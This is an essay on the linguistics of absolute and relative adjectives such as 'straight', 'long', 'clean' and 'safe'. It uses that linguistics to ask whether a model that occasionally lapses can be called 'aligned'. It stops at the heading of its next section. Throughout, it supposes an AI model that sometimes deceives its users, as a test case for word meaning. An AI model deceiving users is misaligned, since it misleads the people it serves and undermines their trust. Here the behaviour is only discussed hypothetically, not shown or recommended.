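# Absolute and relative adjectives, and what it takes to call an AI model "safe" or "aligned"

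## How adjectives of degree get their standards

People commonly call an AI model aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues goals that they did not intend. These definitions do not specify how much of the intended behaviour a model has to show, or how reliably, to count as aligned. They therefore do not settle whether it is a contradiction to say of a model, "It is aligned, but it sometimes deceives its users."

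A gradable adjective is one that allows "more" and "less", such as "tall", "wet" or "safe". Some are relative, meaning that context sets their standard. A jockey can be tall at a height that would be short for a basketball player. Others are absolute, meaning that their standard is an end of a scale. A rod must have no bends to be straight, and any bend makes it bent.

"The rod is long, but it could be longer" and "The rod is bent, but only slightly" both sound normal, but "The rod is straight, but there is a bend in it" sounds like a mistake the speaker should correct. If "aligned" works like "straight", the remark about the deceptive model has the same problem. If it works like "long", a model can occasionally deceive people and still count as aligned. To decide between them, we need an account of what a bare adjective means, and the usual account starts from measurement.

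### From a measurement to a standard

On this account, the core of an adjective's meaning is a function that takes a thing and returns an amount, called a degree. "Long" takes a rod and returns its length. A scale is an ordered set of degrees. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, a 2005 paper by the linguists Kennedy and McNally, describes a scale by its degrees, its dimension (such as length, cost or temperature) and its direction. The scales for opposites such as "long" and "short" have the same degrees and dimension but opposite directions, so rod A is longer than rod B exactly when rod B is shorter than rod A.

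The comparative is the easy case. "Rod A is longer than rod B" is true if A's degree of length is greater than B's, and we can judge this without knowing whether either rod is long. The two degrees must come from the same dimension. A door can be wider than it is tall, but it makes no sense to call it wider than it is heavy.

The positive form, the bare adjective in "The rod is long," is harder to explain. The sentence mentions only the rod's own degree of length, but its truth also depends on a second degree, the standard, which is the amount a thing must reach for the positive form to be true of it. Many linguists assume that a silent element called "pos" combines with the adjective and supplies the standard. This assumption is the least secure part of the theory. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, concedes that linguists know of no language in which speakers must pronounce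 such an element, and he regards this as a mystery that nobody has satisfactorily resolved.

A rival tradition does without the silent element. It takes the positive form as basic and builds the comparative from it, so that A is longer than B if some way of drawing the line makes "long" true of A and false of B. Kennedy objects that this account gets small differences wrong. If rod A is five millimetres longer than rod B, "A is longer than B" is true and natural, but "A is long compared to B" is not acceptable. On the rival account, the line that makes the first sentence true should make the second acceptable too. The dispute is unsettled, and both traditions still have to explain where the line falls when somebody just says "long".

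The comparison class sets the standard for a relative adjective such as "expensive". This class is the set of things against which speakers judge the one they are talking about. In Kennedy and McNally's example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a NASA project, so "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false when the comparison class is missions to outer space. The same sentence is true in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles.

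Kennedy proposes that a long rod is one whose length stands out in the context. The average length of the comparison class is too exact to be the standard. People easily reject the claim that if one rod is at least of average length, a very slightly shorter rod is too, since the average might fall between the two. They find the claim hard to reject when "long" replaces "at least of average length", and Kennedy infers that the positive form "long" has a vaguer meaning.

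In 2007 Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, brought the relative and absolute adjectives under one condition. Write m(x) for the degree to which a thing x has the property, and s(m) for the standard. The positive form is true of x if m(x) ≥ s(m). With a relative adjective, context has to supply s(m). With an absolute adjective, an end of the scale S does the job, and the condition takes one of the two special forms that Kennedy and McNally had already given:

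- Relative, as in "The rod is long": m(x) ≥ s(m). The rod is at least as long as a rod must be, in this context, to stand out for its length.
- Minimum-standard, as in "The rod is bent": m(x) > min(S). The rod has more than the lowest possible degree of bend, so it has some bend.
- Maximum-standard, as in "The rod is straight": m(x) = max(S). The rod has the highest possible degree of straightness, so nothing could be straighter.

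The comparison class matters only for relative adjectives. "Straight" is absolute, so whether a rod is straight doesn't depend on whether the other rods in the shop are crooked.

### Four kinds of scale

An adjective can have an endpoint as its standard only if its scale has one. Kennedy and McNally distinguish four kinds of scale, which they write as intervals between 0 and 1. A square bracket means that the limit is a degree on the scale, and a round bracket means that the degrees only approach it.

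| Scale | Degrees | Example pair | Which word goes with "completely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at both ends | (0, 1) | tall / short | neither |
| Closed below only | [0, 1) | bent / straight | straight |
| Closed above only | (0, 1] | pure / impure | pure |
| Closed at both ends | [0, 1] | full / empty | both |

The last column gives the evidence for the other three. "Completely" means to the top of a scale, so it should fit only adjectives whose scale has a top. Opposites share one scale in reverse, so the top for one word is the bottom for the other. The scale for "full" and "empty" has two ends, because a glass can be completely full or completely empty. The scale for "bent" and "straight" has only one, because a rod with no bend is completely straight, but there is no limit to how bent it can get. Kennedy and McNally group "safe" and "dangerous" with "pure" and "impure", because a treatment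 can be completely safe but hardly completely dangerous.

We can use the word "half" to test whether a scale is fully closed. "Half" refers to the midpoint of a scale, which exists only if the scale has both a top and a bottom. A glass can be half full and a door can be half closed, but "The rope is half long" makes no sense.

Kennedy and McNally treat the scale of length as open, with no lowest degree, and they anticipate the objection that a length of zero seems to be as low as lengths can go. If the scale for "long" had a lowest degree, they argue, that degree would be the highest degree of shortness, and a rod could be "completely short". English speakers don't talk like that, so the scale that matters for grammar excludes zero. This answer is a little uncomfortable, because it gives more weight to reactions to a handful of modifiers than to what everyone knows about lengths. It also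 implies that an adjective's scale can't be read straight off the property it describes, since the property may have a natural limit that the scale lacks.

### Why an endpoint becomes the standard

Adjectives with open scales are relative, since an open scale has no endpoint to serve as a standard, and Kennedy and McNally find no exceptions. Adjectives whose scales have an endpoint are mostly absolute. Kennedy and McNally call the endpoint the default standard for these adjectives and allow exceptions.

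People could have used "full" for any glass that holds more than most, even though the scale of fullness has a top. Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* explains why the top is the default standard with a principle called Interpretive Economy. Hearers work out what would make a sentence true from the conventional meanings of its words as far as they can, and use context "only as a last resort". An adjective's scale is part of its conventional meaning, so if the scale has an end, hearers use that end as the standard. The scale for "tall" has no ends, so hearers have to get the standard from context, such as whether the people being compared are jockeys or basketball players.

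Interpretive Economy does not determine which end to use when a scale has two. A door that is open a crack is open, so "open" takes the bottom of its scale, and "closed" takes the top of the same scale reversed. Kennedy and McNally propose that for adjectives that come from verbs, such as "aligned", the choice depends on the role the described thing plays in the event. Mowing progresses through a lawn bit by bit and is not over until the mower has covered all of it, so half-cut grass is not yet cut, and "cut" has a maximum standard. Getting acquainted with the facts of a case does not progress through the detective part by part. A detective who is partially acquainted with the facts is acquainted with them, so "acquainted" has a minimum standard.

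Franke, in *On Scales, Salience & Referential Language Use (A Revisit)*, raises two objections to Interpretive Economy. The first is that it may be circular. The principle works only if the ends of a scale are salient, and perhaps they seem salient just because we already use words like "full" and "closed" for them. The second is that a principle of interpretation should have some benefit that explains how people came to follow it, and Kennedy identifies none for his. In 2008, Christopher Potts had tried to explain this with an evolutionary game in which speakers and hearers do better the closer their standards are to each other. If the population starts with a slight leaning towards endpoints, everyone ends up using them. Franke replies that this assumes the preference it is meant to explain. Worse, the same game without the initial leaning would also drive users of "tall" to one fixed standard,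 which "tall" does not have.

Franke proposes instead to derive the pattern from how people use adjectives to point things out. He simulated a game in which a sender describes one object among several and a receiver guesses which one the sender means. The sender picks the property on which the object is most of an outlier, and the receiver picks the object that has that property to the most extreme degree. Although neither reasons about the other, they often reached more than 80 per cent of the best possible score. Senders chose properties with extreme values, which cluster near the ends of a closed scale but can lie anywhere far from the middle of an open one. Franke acknowledges as a drawback that the model seems to predict that even closed-scale adjectives should vary somewhat with context.

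A third explanation, due to Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, gives scale structure no direct role. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with garden poles in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*. A hearer who is told "That pole is long" knows roughly how the lengths of poles vary and assumes that the speaker meant to be informative. If three quarters of all poles met the standard for "long", the remark would be too weak to be worth making, and if only one in a hundred did, it would be unlikely to be true. The hearer therefore settles on a range of probable standards somewhere above the average. The same reasoning gives a different result for "straight", because the things people call straight are distributed differently. Many nails, for example, are straight or very nearly so, and the probable standards cluster near the top of the scale.

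These explanations agree about rods and glasses but differ on less familiar cases. On Kennedy's account, a scale that has a top is enough to put the standard there. Lassiter and Goodman make the standard depend on how many things get near the top, so if almost nothing had the property fully, one would expect the standard to fall, even though the scale still had a top.

### Tests with rods, glasses and doors

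The formulas make different predictions about what a speaker can consistently go on to say, and linguists use these predictions to sort adjectives.

If "open" is true of anything above the bottom of its scale, then a door that is not open has no opening at all. This is correct, since "The door isn't open, but it is ajar" is a contradiction. A door that is not open is therefore closed, and a door that is not closed is open, because "closed" stops applying exactly where "open" starts. Relative opposites such as "long" and "short" leave a gap between them, so a rod that is not long need not be short and may be of ordinary length.

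With a maximum-standard adjective, the positive statement should be the strong one. If a glass is full, nothing could be fuller. This is hard to test because people call a glass "full" even when it could hold another drop. Kennedy and McNally address this with a joke in which one drinker says, "Your glass is empty; let me get you another beer," and the other objects that there are still a few drops left in it. The objection is funny because it is pedantic, but it can only be pedantic if "empty" strictly means that the glass has nothing in it. By contrast, if someone hears that a rod is long and objects that longer rods exist, the objection is irrelevant.

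Comparatives leave less room for loose talk. If rod A is straighter than rod B, then B is not straight, because it falls short of the top of the scale. If A is more bent than B, then A is bent, because it has at least some bend. But if A is longer than B, it doesn't follow that either rod is long, since both could be very short.

Absolute and relative adjectives also take different modifiers. A rod can be completely straight or slightly bent, but "completely long" is odd, and so is "slightly long" unless it means slightly too long, in which case the excess is measured from a minimum. "Completely" and "totally" can also be plain intensifiers, as in "I'm totally intrigued by bowling." One test is whether the speaker can add that there could be more. "The line is totally straight, though you can make it straighter" is contradictory, so "totally" marks a maximum there. It is only an intensifier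 in the bowling example, because a person who is totally intrigued by bowling can meet somebody even more intrigued.

"Very", by contrast, raises a standard that context has set, so it works with "long" but sounds odd with "open". People seldom call a door "very open"; they say "wide open". When "very" modifies an absolute adjective, Kennedy and McNally think the speaker is already using the adjective loosely, since "very full" tends to suggest something less than full.

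The modifiers "half" and "partially" distinguish the two classes of absolute adjectives. A partially full glass is not full, so the standard for "full" is at the top of its scale. A half-open door is open, so the standard for "open" is at the bottom. Kennedy and McNally add that the test presupposes an absolute adjective, so it can show which endpoint is the standard but not whether the word has an endpoint standard at all.

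Another test is to ask for an object by using the adjective. If a one-metre rod is next to a rod of a metre and a half and someone asks for "the long one", anyone will hand over the longer rod, whether or not a metre and a half would ordinarily count as long. With only two rods in view, the standard can fall between their lengths. If the rods differ by only five millimetres, "the longer one" still works but "the long one" fails. "Straight" shows the reverse pattern. If one rod has a barely visible bend and the other has none, "the straight one" still picks out the second rod. But a fixed standard cannot be lowered to fit the objects in view. If one glass is a third full and another is two thirds full, someone who asks for "the full one" has, on this analysis, asked for something that is not there.

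The sorites argument, an ancient puzzle about small steps, also serves as a test. One version uses a row of rods, the first three metres long and each of the rest a millimetre shorter than the one before. The three-metre rod is long. It seems undeniable that if any rod in the row is long, the next one is too, since a millimetre cannot make the difference. But applying that premise 2,900 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a ten-centimetre rod is long, and it is very hard to say which step to reject.

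In the same row for "straight", each rod is slightly more bent than the one before. In most conversations people would again accept each small step. But Kennedy observes that with "straight", unlike "long", a speaker can say she means perfectly straight and reject the very first step. With "bent", the row runs the other way, and she can accept every step except the last, from a rod with the least bend to a rod with none. Linguists call this kind of sharpening a natural precisification. The last test, and the one that helps most with "aligned", is whether some ordinary context makes the word exact.

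The adjective "straight" has an exact standard. Xiang and colleagues imagine the owner of a dive bar who calls his slightly bent pool cues straight, which is acceptable. It would be inappropriate for an engineer to say the same of a sensitive machine's axle with the same amount of bend, because the exact standard applies there. "Long" has no such standard. The same researchers imagine a customer looking for a pole to support a small tree, in a shop where the poles range from one metre to three in steps of a centimetre, each marked with its length. The customer will call some of the poles long, say that others are not, and hesitate over a range in the middle, even though she knows the length of every pole and what she wants it for. An engineer who needed a pole of a certain length would have to give a figure instead of relying on the word "long".

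### Vagueness and imprecision

The customer runs into vagueness, because the word has borderline cases that no natural context removes. The bar owner is being imprecise, using a word loosely even though it has an exact standard. The two look similar in casual talk, since both let a speaker use a word without a sharp boundary. The difference becomes clear when somebody insists on accuracy. A theatre owner complaining to a band's manager about ticket sales can call the house empty when a few seats are taken, but should not say so to a detective who wants to know whether a murder suspect was in the audience.

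Philosophers and linguists have different explanations for why a strictly false sentence can be acceptable. The philosopher Peter Unger held in 1975 that such sentences are just false and that people put up with them. Peter Lasersohn's later theory gives every expression a "pragmatic halo", a set of near-meanings whose differences from the real meaning do not matter in the context. In a big theatre on a slow night, the halo of "empty" includes "empty but for a few people". Kennedy and McNally also mention a version in which context sets how finely the scale is divided. A line of eleven and three quarter inches counts as maximal on a ruler marked only in half inches, but not on one marked in sixteenths. Linguists still debate whether looseness belongs to the meaning of a word or to the way people reason about its use.

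One objection to maximum standards is that no physical rod is perfectly straight, so if "straight" means perfectly straight, it is true of no rod, and every rod is bent. Kennedy grants that in practice people use "straight" to mean something like "close to straight". He finds it all the more remarkable that they can also use it to draw a sharp line between two nearly identical rods, which they cannot do with "long". This shows that speakers can use "straight" in a way they cannot use "long", but not that they have the exact meaning in mind when nobody is pressing them to be precise.

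Someone who calls an occasionally deceptive model aligned can be defended in two ways. She may have been speaking loosely, in which case a listener with more at stake can hold her to the exact meaning, and she has to take the word back. Or she may have been applying a standard that context had set and that the model meets. The deception may then be alarming, but it does not make her statement false. A listener who wants a model that never deceives anyone has to ask for that explicitly.

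The tests classify a particular reading of a word, and a word may have several. Kennedy and McNally's example is "dry". It is relative when it describes a region, since one part of the country can be drier than another though both are dry, and a region can be neither dry nor wet. It is absolute when it describes glasses on a draining board, since if the glasses are drier than the plates, the plates are not dry. "My hands are dry" can mean either that the skin lacks moisture or that there is no water on it. Adding "very" allows only the first reading, and adding "partially" allows only the second.

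## The view that the standard is the maximum

On the strictest view, nobody can truly call the occasionally deceptive model aligned. This view takes "safe" to mean free of danger and "aligned" to mean free of misalignment, so one lapse makes "This model is aligned" false, just as one bend makes "The rod is straight" false. Linguists have worked out the case for "safe" in some detail, but the case for "aligned" rests mostly on analogy with "safe".

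### Safe as free of danger

Rotstein and Winter's *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004) uses "safe" and "dangerous" as its first example of an asymmetric pair. A thing is dangerous if it has some danger and safe if it has none. If the pair were symmetric, a thing would also be safe if it had some safety and dangerous if it had none, but a dangerous road can have a perfectly safe stretch at the end. "Clean" and "dirty" are asymmetric in the same way, because a clean knife has no dirt on it but a dirty knife may be clean in places. Rotstein and Winter call adjectives with a maximum standard, such as "safe" and "clean", total, and adjectives with a minimum standard, such as "dangerous" and "dirty", partial.

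Other linguists had noticed a similar pattern in how people talk about groups and parts. In Yoon's 1996 example, the answer to "Are the toys dirty?" is yes even if only some of them are, but the answer to "Are the toys clean?" is yes only if they all are. Rossdeutscher and Kamp made the same point about bodies. One sick organ makes a man sick, but he is healthy only if every part of him is. If a model's actions are like the toys, one bad action makes the model misaligned, and it is aligned only if none of its actions are bad.

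Rotstein and Winter's evidence comes from the modifiers "almost", "slightly" and "completely". "Almost safe" is an ordinary phrase, but "almost dangerous" is odd unless the speaker explains it, for example by saying that a road is too bumpy to be safe but that a careful driver could cope with it. Even with an explanation, "The glass is dirty but it is almost clean" makes sense, while "The glass is clean but it is almost dirty" does not. "Slightly" shows the opposite pattern, since "slightly dangerous" is normal and "slightly safe" is doubtful. With "completely", the difference appears in comparisons. If two towels are completely dry, neither can be a little wetter than the other, but if they are completely wet, one can still be a little drier.

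Rotstein and Winter explain these judgments with a rule about where "safe" begins. Write d(x) for the amount of danger in a thing x, and 0 for the lowest amount of danger that matters in the context:

- "x is safe" is true if d(x) is no greater than 0.
- "x is dangerous" is true if d(x) reaches a standard that context can put anywhere on the scale of danger. By default, any danger above 0 is enough.

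"Almost" picks out a short stretch just before an adjective's standard. "Safe" always has such a stretch, because things with a little danger fall there. "Dangerous" has one only if the context has raised its standard above zero, as the speaker does with the bumpy road. Everything in that stretch has some danger and so is not safe, which is why nothing can be safe but almost dangerous. "Slightly" picks out the beginning of an adjective's range. "Dangerous" always covers a range, but "safe" may cover only a single point, which has no beginning to pick out.

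Because context can raise the standard for "dangerous", the rule allows some things to be neither safe nor dangerous, just as a moist towel may be neither wet nor dry. If "aligned" and "misaligned" follow the same rule, a model with one trivial lapse is not aligned, but it is not necessarily misaligned.

Kennedy and McNally take a similar view of "safe" because its scale has a top, as the phrase "completely safe" shows. They also list "fully straightened teeth" among the phrases that show a closed scale, and "aligned" seems to work the same way. An orthodontist straightens teeth by degrees and has finished when they are straight, just as a mechanic has finished aligning a car's wheels when they are in line. If "aligned" has this meaning for AI models, a partly aligned model is one that its developers have not finished aligning. Safety engineers are similarly divided between defining safety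 as freedom from harm and defining it as acceptable risk.

Rotstein and Winter relax the strict rule later in their paper. Some maximum-standard adjectives combine with "slightly", as in "The door is slightly closed", and a door can be closed without being completely closed. They therefore revise the rule so that zero danger is the standard for "completely safe", while plain "safe" may allow a little danger. For "straight", "healthy" and "clear", the revision changes nothing, because most speakers hear no difference between the word alone and the word with "completely". "Safe" is a less clear case. If "slightly safe" is odd, then by their reasoning safe things usually have to be completely safe. But they mark "slightly safe" as only doubtful and "slightly straight" as unacceptable, so their evidence for zero danger as the standard is stronger for "completely safe" than for "safe".

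### Unger's argument that nothing is flat

A maximum standard may be so high that nothing meets it. Peter Unger argued in 1971, and again in his 1975 book *Ignorance*, that hardly anything is flat. Stoutenburg's reconstruction of the argument, in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, starts from paraphrases. "This surface is very flat" means much the same as "This surface is very nearly flat". But "This surface is very bumpy" does not mean that the surface is very nearly bumpy, because a nearly bumpy surface is not bumpy. Unger explains this by saying that flatness is a limit. Surfaces can be closer to it or further from it, but nothing could be flatter than a flat surface. Stoutenburg's desk has small nicks and a slight curve, so by this standard it is not flat, and the same is true of nearly every physical surface.

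Unger used "flat" to introduce his argument about "certain". On his view, a person who is certain of something has no doubt about it, so she cannot be more certain of anything else. People are hardly ever certain in this sense. Unger also held that knowing something requires being certain of it, and he concluded that people know hardly anything.

The same argument applies to models. Suppose a developer calls a model aligned although it lapsed in three of a thousand tests. A critic points to another model that lapsed only once, and the developer agrees that it is better aligned. If nothing can be better aligned than an aligned model, the developer's model was not aligned. The same reasoning rules out the critic's model once somebody finds a better one, and so on until they reach a model that never lapses. Language models choose their words by probability, so even a very unlikely bad answer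 usually has some chance of appearing. Almost no models, and perhaps none, would then be aligned.

Few people writing about AI, if any, seem to defend this view as an account of the word "aligned". Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) come close in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, where they write that nobody can list all of a model's possible uses and outputs "to reach a fully aligned end state", because models are probabilistic and serve general purposes. This is a limit on what developers can achieve by listing cases, and it does not follow that a model short of that state is not aligned. The word "fully" would also add little if "aligned" already meant "fully aligned". Their review of 94 papers on value alignment found that most do not define values. Without a definition, it would be difficult to say what complete alignment with human values is.

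One problem with Unger's conclusion is that it would make "aligned" true of no model and, if any lapse is enough, "misaligned" true of every model. Neither word could then distinguish a model that regularly deceives people from one that once misread a request. A defender of the maximum can reply that we can still compare models, since one can be much closer to aligned than another. Unger said something similar about knowledge. Stoutenburg is usually close enough to knowing where his car is for practical purposes, but not if he needs the car to stop an emergency from becoming a disaster.

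Another objection is that Unger has the meaning of the words wrong. *Unger's Defense of Skepticism* (Andre, 1982) argues that table tops and floors are flat in the ordinary sense of the word. Stoutenburg replies that people often knowingly say false things. A teacher may call a sloppy figure on the board a square, and a friend who says "I'll be there in a minute" may take two, but nobody concludes that two minutes are sometimes one minute.

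The reply shows that common use does not guarantee truth, but it leaves open whether "flat" is like "a minute". Stoutenburg grants that some of Unger's supposedly inconsistent sentences may be only awkward, and that there is no agreed way to tell inconsistent sentences from awkward ones without already knowing what the words mean. He also grants that defenders of the view must explain why it is so often appropriate to call something flat when it is not. Unger had abandoned the view by 1984.

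### Keeping the maximum but allowing loose use

Peter Lasersohn's theory of pragmatic halos, the sets of near-meanings around words, is one such account. Siu, in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, shows how it applies to whole sentences. The exact meaning of "aligned" might be "never lapses", and its halo might also contain "lapses less than once in a hundred tasks". Combining each meaning with "this model" gives a set of claims. The sentence "this model is aligned" is true only if the exact claim is true, but it is close enough to true if any claim in the set is true. The developer whose model lapsed in three of a thousand tests has therefore said something false but acceptable.

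An alternative is to put the looseness into the scale, as with Kennedy and McNally's coarse and fine rulers. Sassoon and Zevakhina's *Granularity shifting* (2012) defines one scale as finer than another if it separates some things that the other treats as equal and keeps separate everything that the other separates. On this account, an adjective's standard can remain the top of its scale while the scale becomes coarser or finer, so the developer's statement may be true.

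Take four models that have each done 10,000 tasks, and round their lapse rates to the nearest unit.

| Lapses in 10,000 tasks | Rate in whole per cents | Rate in tenths | Rate in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.60% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

When lapse rates are measured in whole per cents, the model with 30 lapses has a rate of zero and is level with the perfect model at the top of the scale, so "aligned" is true of it. When they are measured in tenths of a per cent, its rate is 0.3 per cent and it falls short of the top, so "aligned" is false of it. "Aligned" is true of the model with four lapses on both scales, and becomes false only when the unit is a hundredth of a per cent. As the scale becomes finer, "aligned" applies to fewer models, and "misaligned" applies to more if it has a minimum standard on the same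 scale.

The right unit depends on what the speakers need. Someone who gives the 0.3 per cent model five tasks a week can expect to wait more than a year for a lapse, and may reasonably measure in whole per cents. A company that gives it ten million tasks a day can expect 30,000 lapses a day. The user and the company can therefore disagree about whether the model is aligned even if they agree about everything it does.

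If rates are rounded to whole per cents, the maximum standard picks out the same models as a rule that any model with a rate below 0.5 per cent is aligned, but the two allow different comparisons. In whole per cents, models with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent are tied, so a speaker who calls both aligned cannot add that one is better aligned than the other without changing to a finer scale. If context had set a threshold at 0.5 per cent instead, she could compare the models that meet it as freely as she compares two long rods.

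Context can also change what counts as a lapse. Rotstein and Winter point out that cloth for clothing counts as free of dirt if it has no visible spots, but a nurse who wants to use it as a bandage will count it as free of dirt only if it is sterile. The zero on the scale of dirt is the lowest amount that matters in the context. The philosopher Fred Dretske made the same argument against Unger in 1981, in a passage quoted by Hauptli (2013) in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger’s “A Defense of Skepticism”*. A warehouse with light bulbs in it can be really empty, because light bulbs don't count as things for this purpose. Dretske called such concepts "relationally absolute": an empty warehouse must contain none of the relevant things, but context determines which things are relevant.

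For a model, this could mean that deceiving a user counts as misalignment but making a spelling mistake does not. An aligned model must still have no lapses of the kind that counts. Someone who calls an occasionally deceptive model aligned would then have to argue that the deceptions do not matter for the purpose at hand, and could not defend the claim by saying that they are rare.

David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), explains how standards of precision change during a conversation. If nobody objects to a remark, the standards tend to shift to make it acceptable. If one person says that Italy is shaped like a boot and nobody objects, the standards are low enough for another to say that France is hexagonal. If somebody denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences, the standards rise and it is no longer acceptable to call France hexagonal. Lewis observes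 that standards rise more easily than they fall, though he does not know why. A speaker who keeps raising them can therefore seem to win every argument.

Lewis diagnoses Unger's argument this way. He agrees that "flat" is absolute and that it is inconsistent to say that one thing is flat and another is flatter. But when Unger says that the desk is flatter than the pavement, he brings in bumps that were too small to matter when his opponent called the pavement flat. The opponent can no longer say that the pavement is flat, but his earlier statement was acceptable under the standards that applied when he made it. Lewis compares this with saying "It is morning" in the morning and "It is afternoon" in the afternoon. Similarly, a critic who brings up a model's rare lapses may make it wrong to go on calling the model aligned, without showing that the developer was wrong to call it aligned before.

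Stoutenburg rejects both Dretske's reply and Lewis's. On Stoutenburg's view, if the mirror is flatter than the road, at most one of them is flat, even though they are different types of surface. A term whose demands vary with the type of surface is, for Stoutenburg, not absolute. But Lewis can accept that the mirror and the road are not both flat under the standards that the comparison requires, while denying that those standards applied all along.

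Sassoon and Zevakhina tested whether modifiers change the scale as Lewis's account suggests. They proposed that people use a coarse scale for a plain adjective and a finer one when they hear "completely" or "slightly". Speakers can ignore almost invisible specks when they say "The car is clean", but the specks matter when they say "The car is completely clean". Since moving to a finer scale is easier than moving back to a coarser one, people should infer the plain adjective from the modified one more readily than the reverse.

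In the first study, 295 people recruited online read short texts about 34 adjectives, including "safe" and "dangerous". A typical text said that Nick thinks a thing is safe and his mother thinks it is completely safe, and asked whether Nick would agree with his mother. Other texts swapped the two opinions. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("certainly not") to 5 ("certainly yes"). For maximum-standard adjectives with "completely", "entirely" or "perfectly", the average was 4.83 for inferring the plain adjective from the modified one and 4.24 for the reverse. For minimum-standard adjectives with "slightly", "somewhat" or "a bit", the corresponding averages were 4.28 and 4.01.

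The results fit the account, but the figures for "completely" give little reason to prefer it to other theories. Nearly every theory implies that a completely safe thing is safe, and a theory on which a thing can be safe without being maximally safe also predicts more doubt about inferring "completely safe" from "safe". The figures for "slightly" are more informative. If any dirt at all makes a thing dirty, then "dirty" and "slightly dirty" are true of the same things, so something else, such as a change of scale, must explain why the results for inferring "dirty" from "slightly dirty" differ from those for the reverse.

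A second study, with 161 participants, used a scale from 1 to 7 and added relative adjectives such as "long". The inference from the plain adjective to the one with "completely" averaged 6.03 for maximum-standard adjectives and 5.58 for relative ones. The maximum view predicts a difference in that direction, but 5.58 is high for an inference like "long" to "completely long", which suggests that participants were partly just inclined to expect Nick to agree. The averages also pool many adjectives, so they do not establish how people understand "safe" in particular.

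### Two clean towels

The hardest example for a maximum standard to explain comes from Rotstein and Winter: "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue one." The sentence sounds normal, but it would be a contradiction if "clean" meant maximally clean, because neither towel could then be cleaner than the other. "Both treatments are safe, but the new one is safer" sounds just as normal. "Complete" does fit a maximum standard, since Rotstein and Winter find it strange to say that two paintings are complete but that one is more complete than the other.

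Their own theory can explain the towel example because it gives "clean" and "dirty" separate scales. The scale of cleanness can continue past the point where no dirt is left, so two towels can both be free of dirt and still differ in cleanness. Kennedy and McNally's analysis rules this out, because it gives the two words one shared scale, on which having no dirt is the maximum of cleanness. A defender of that analysis has to say that the speaker is using "clean" loosely in the first half of the sentence.

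Siu objects to this defence by putting the sentence into a report of what somebody believes: "Mary believes that both towels are clean but that the red one is cleaner." Siu distinguishes two ways in which this report can describe a sensible belief.

In one story, Mary works for a company that counts a towel as clean after five rounds of boiling and disinfecting, and that charges more for cleaner towels. She has treated the red towel and the blue towel four times each, but she thinks she has treated the red one six times and the blue one five times. She tells the customer that the towels are ready and that the red one will cost more. A colleague can use the report to explain her behaviour to the boss, and "clean" then means clean by the company's standard, even if Mary's own standard is much higher.

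In the other story, people see Mary, who loves animals, wipe a pig's face with the blue towel and keep the red one for herself. They infer that she thinks both towels are clean, because she would not use a dirty towel on the pig. They also infer that she is saving the cleaner one. Here "clean" means clean by Mary's standard, and the report would be false if she did not find the blue towel clean. The people watching her do not need to know how high her standard is.

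If the exact meaning of the embedded sentence is a contradiction, the report literally attributes a contradictory belief to Mary, and the halo has to supply the sensible one. Siu allows that this might work in the first story, where the speaker knows the company's rule, but in the second the speaker does not know how loosely to take "clean". If the halo is too narrow, it leaves out Mary's standard and the report attributes to her a belief she does not have, and if it is too wide, the report is less informative than the speaker meant it to be. Yet the speaker can plainly use the sentence to say something true and informative. Siu infers that the looseness is part of what "clean" means in the context rather than a tolerance for false statements.

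An earlier version of the argument, in Siu's *Intuition and Semantic Explanation* (2018), also uses reports of knowledge. If the strict view is right, "Mary knows that both towels are clean but that the red one is cleaner" should be unacceptable, because nobody can know a contradiction. Rounded numbers raise the same problem. Mary can know that Mozambique has a population of 23.4 million without knowing the exact figure, which is almost certainly different. Likewise, a tester can know that a model's lapse rate is 0.3 per cent without knowing the next decimal place. If "0.3 per cent" meant exactly 0.3 per cent, she usually wouldn't know that the rate is 0.3 per cent.

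A better defence is that the scale changes halfway through the sentence. "Both towels are clean" uses a coarse scale on which the towels tie at the top, and "cleaner" introduces a finer one that separates them. Toledo and Sassoon proposed this in 2011 and noticed that the sentence sounds worse with its halves reversed. This is expected on Lewis's account, because the speaker would have to go from a fine scale back to a coarse one.

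Siu objects that this makes too much acceptable. If the speaker goes on to conclude that the blue towel is not clean, she seems to contradict herself. But if the scale becomes finer partway through what she says, the first "clean" can be true of the blue towel and the last one false of it. The defender can reply that a speaker who adopts the finer scale takes back what she said on the coarser one. But then she should also seem to take back "Both towels are clean" in the original sentence, and she does not. Siu is right to demand a rule about when the scale may change, and the defence is incomplete without one.

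Toledo and Sassoon also weaken the maximum itself. They propose that a towel is clean if it is at least as clean as the relevant alternative versions of that same towel. Two towels can then both be clean although one is cleaner, because each has its own maximum. Siu objects with the example of a pig that is as clean as it could possibly be and a towel that has fewer germs but could be cleaner still. Under the proposal, the pig may be clean while the towel, which is cleaner, is not. Similarly, a crude chatbot could count as aligned because its design allows nothing better, while a better-behaved model could fail to count because its developers could have improved it. This makes the proposal a poor guide to which model to trust, though it may be a fair way to judge the developers' effort.

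Siu concludes that "clean" has no fixed maximum standard and means clean enough for the context, with a limit on how far the standard may drop. The limit comes from two aims that speakers have. They want to say something true, so the standard must be below the maximum, since hardly anything is perfectly clean. They also want to be informative, so the standard falls no further than it has to. Siu does not claim to have ruled out every theory of loose talk, and the argument from belief is strongest against theories that make the literal sentence a contradiction. But the argument removes the easiest way to reconcile a strict meaning of "safe" with the ordinary remark that one safe treatment is safer than another.

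If "aligned" works the way Siu says "clean" does, a model with a few lapses can be aligned in the full sense. But the standard still has to stay near the top of the scale. A model that deceives a third of its users does not become aligned because its competitors deceive half of theirs, just as a half-full bus does not become full because all the others are emptier.

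## The view that the standard is a threshold set by context

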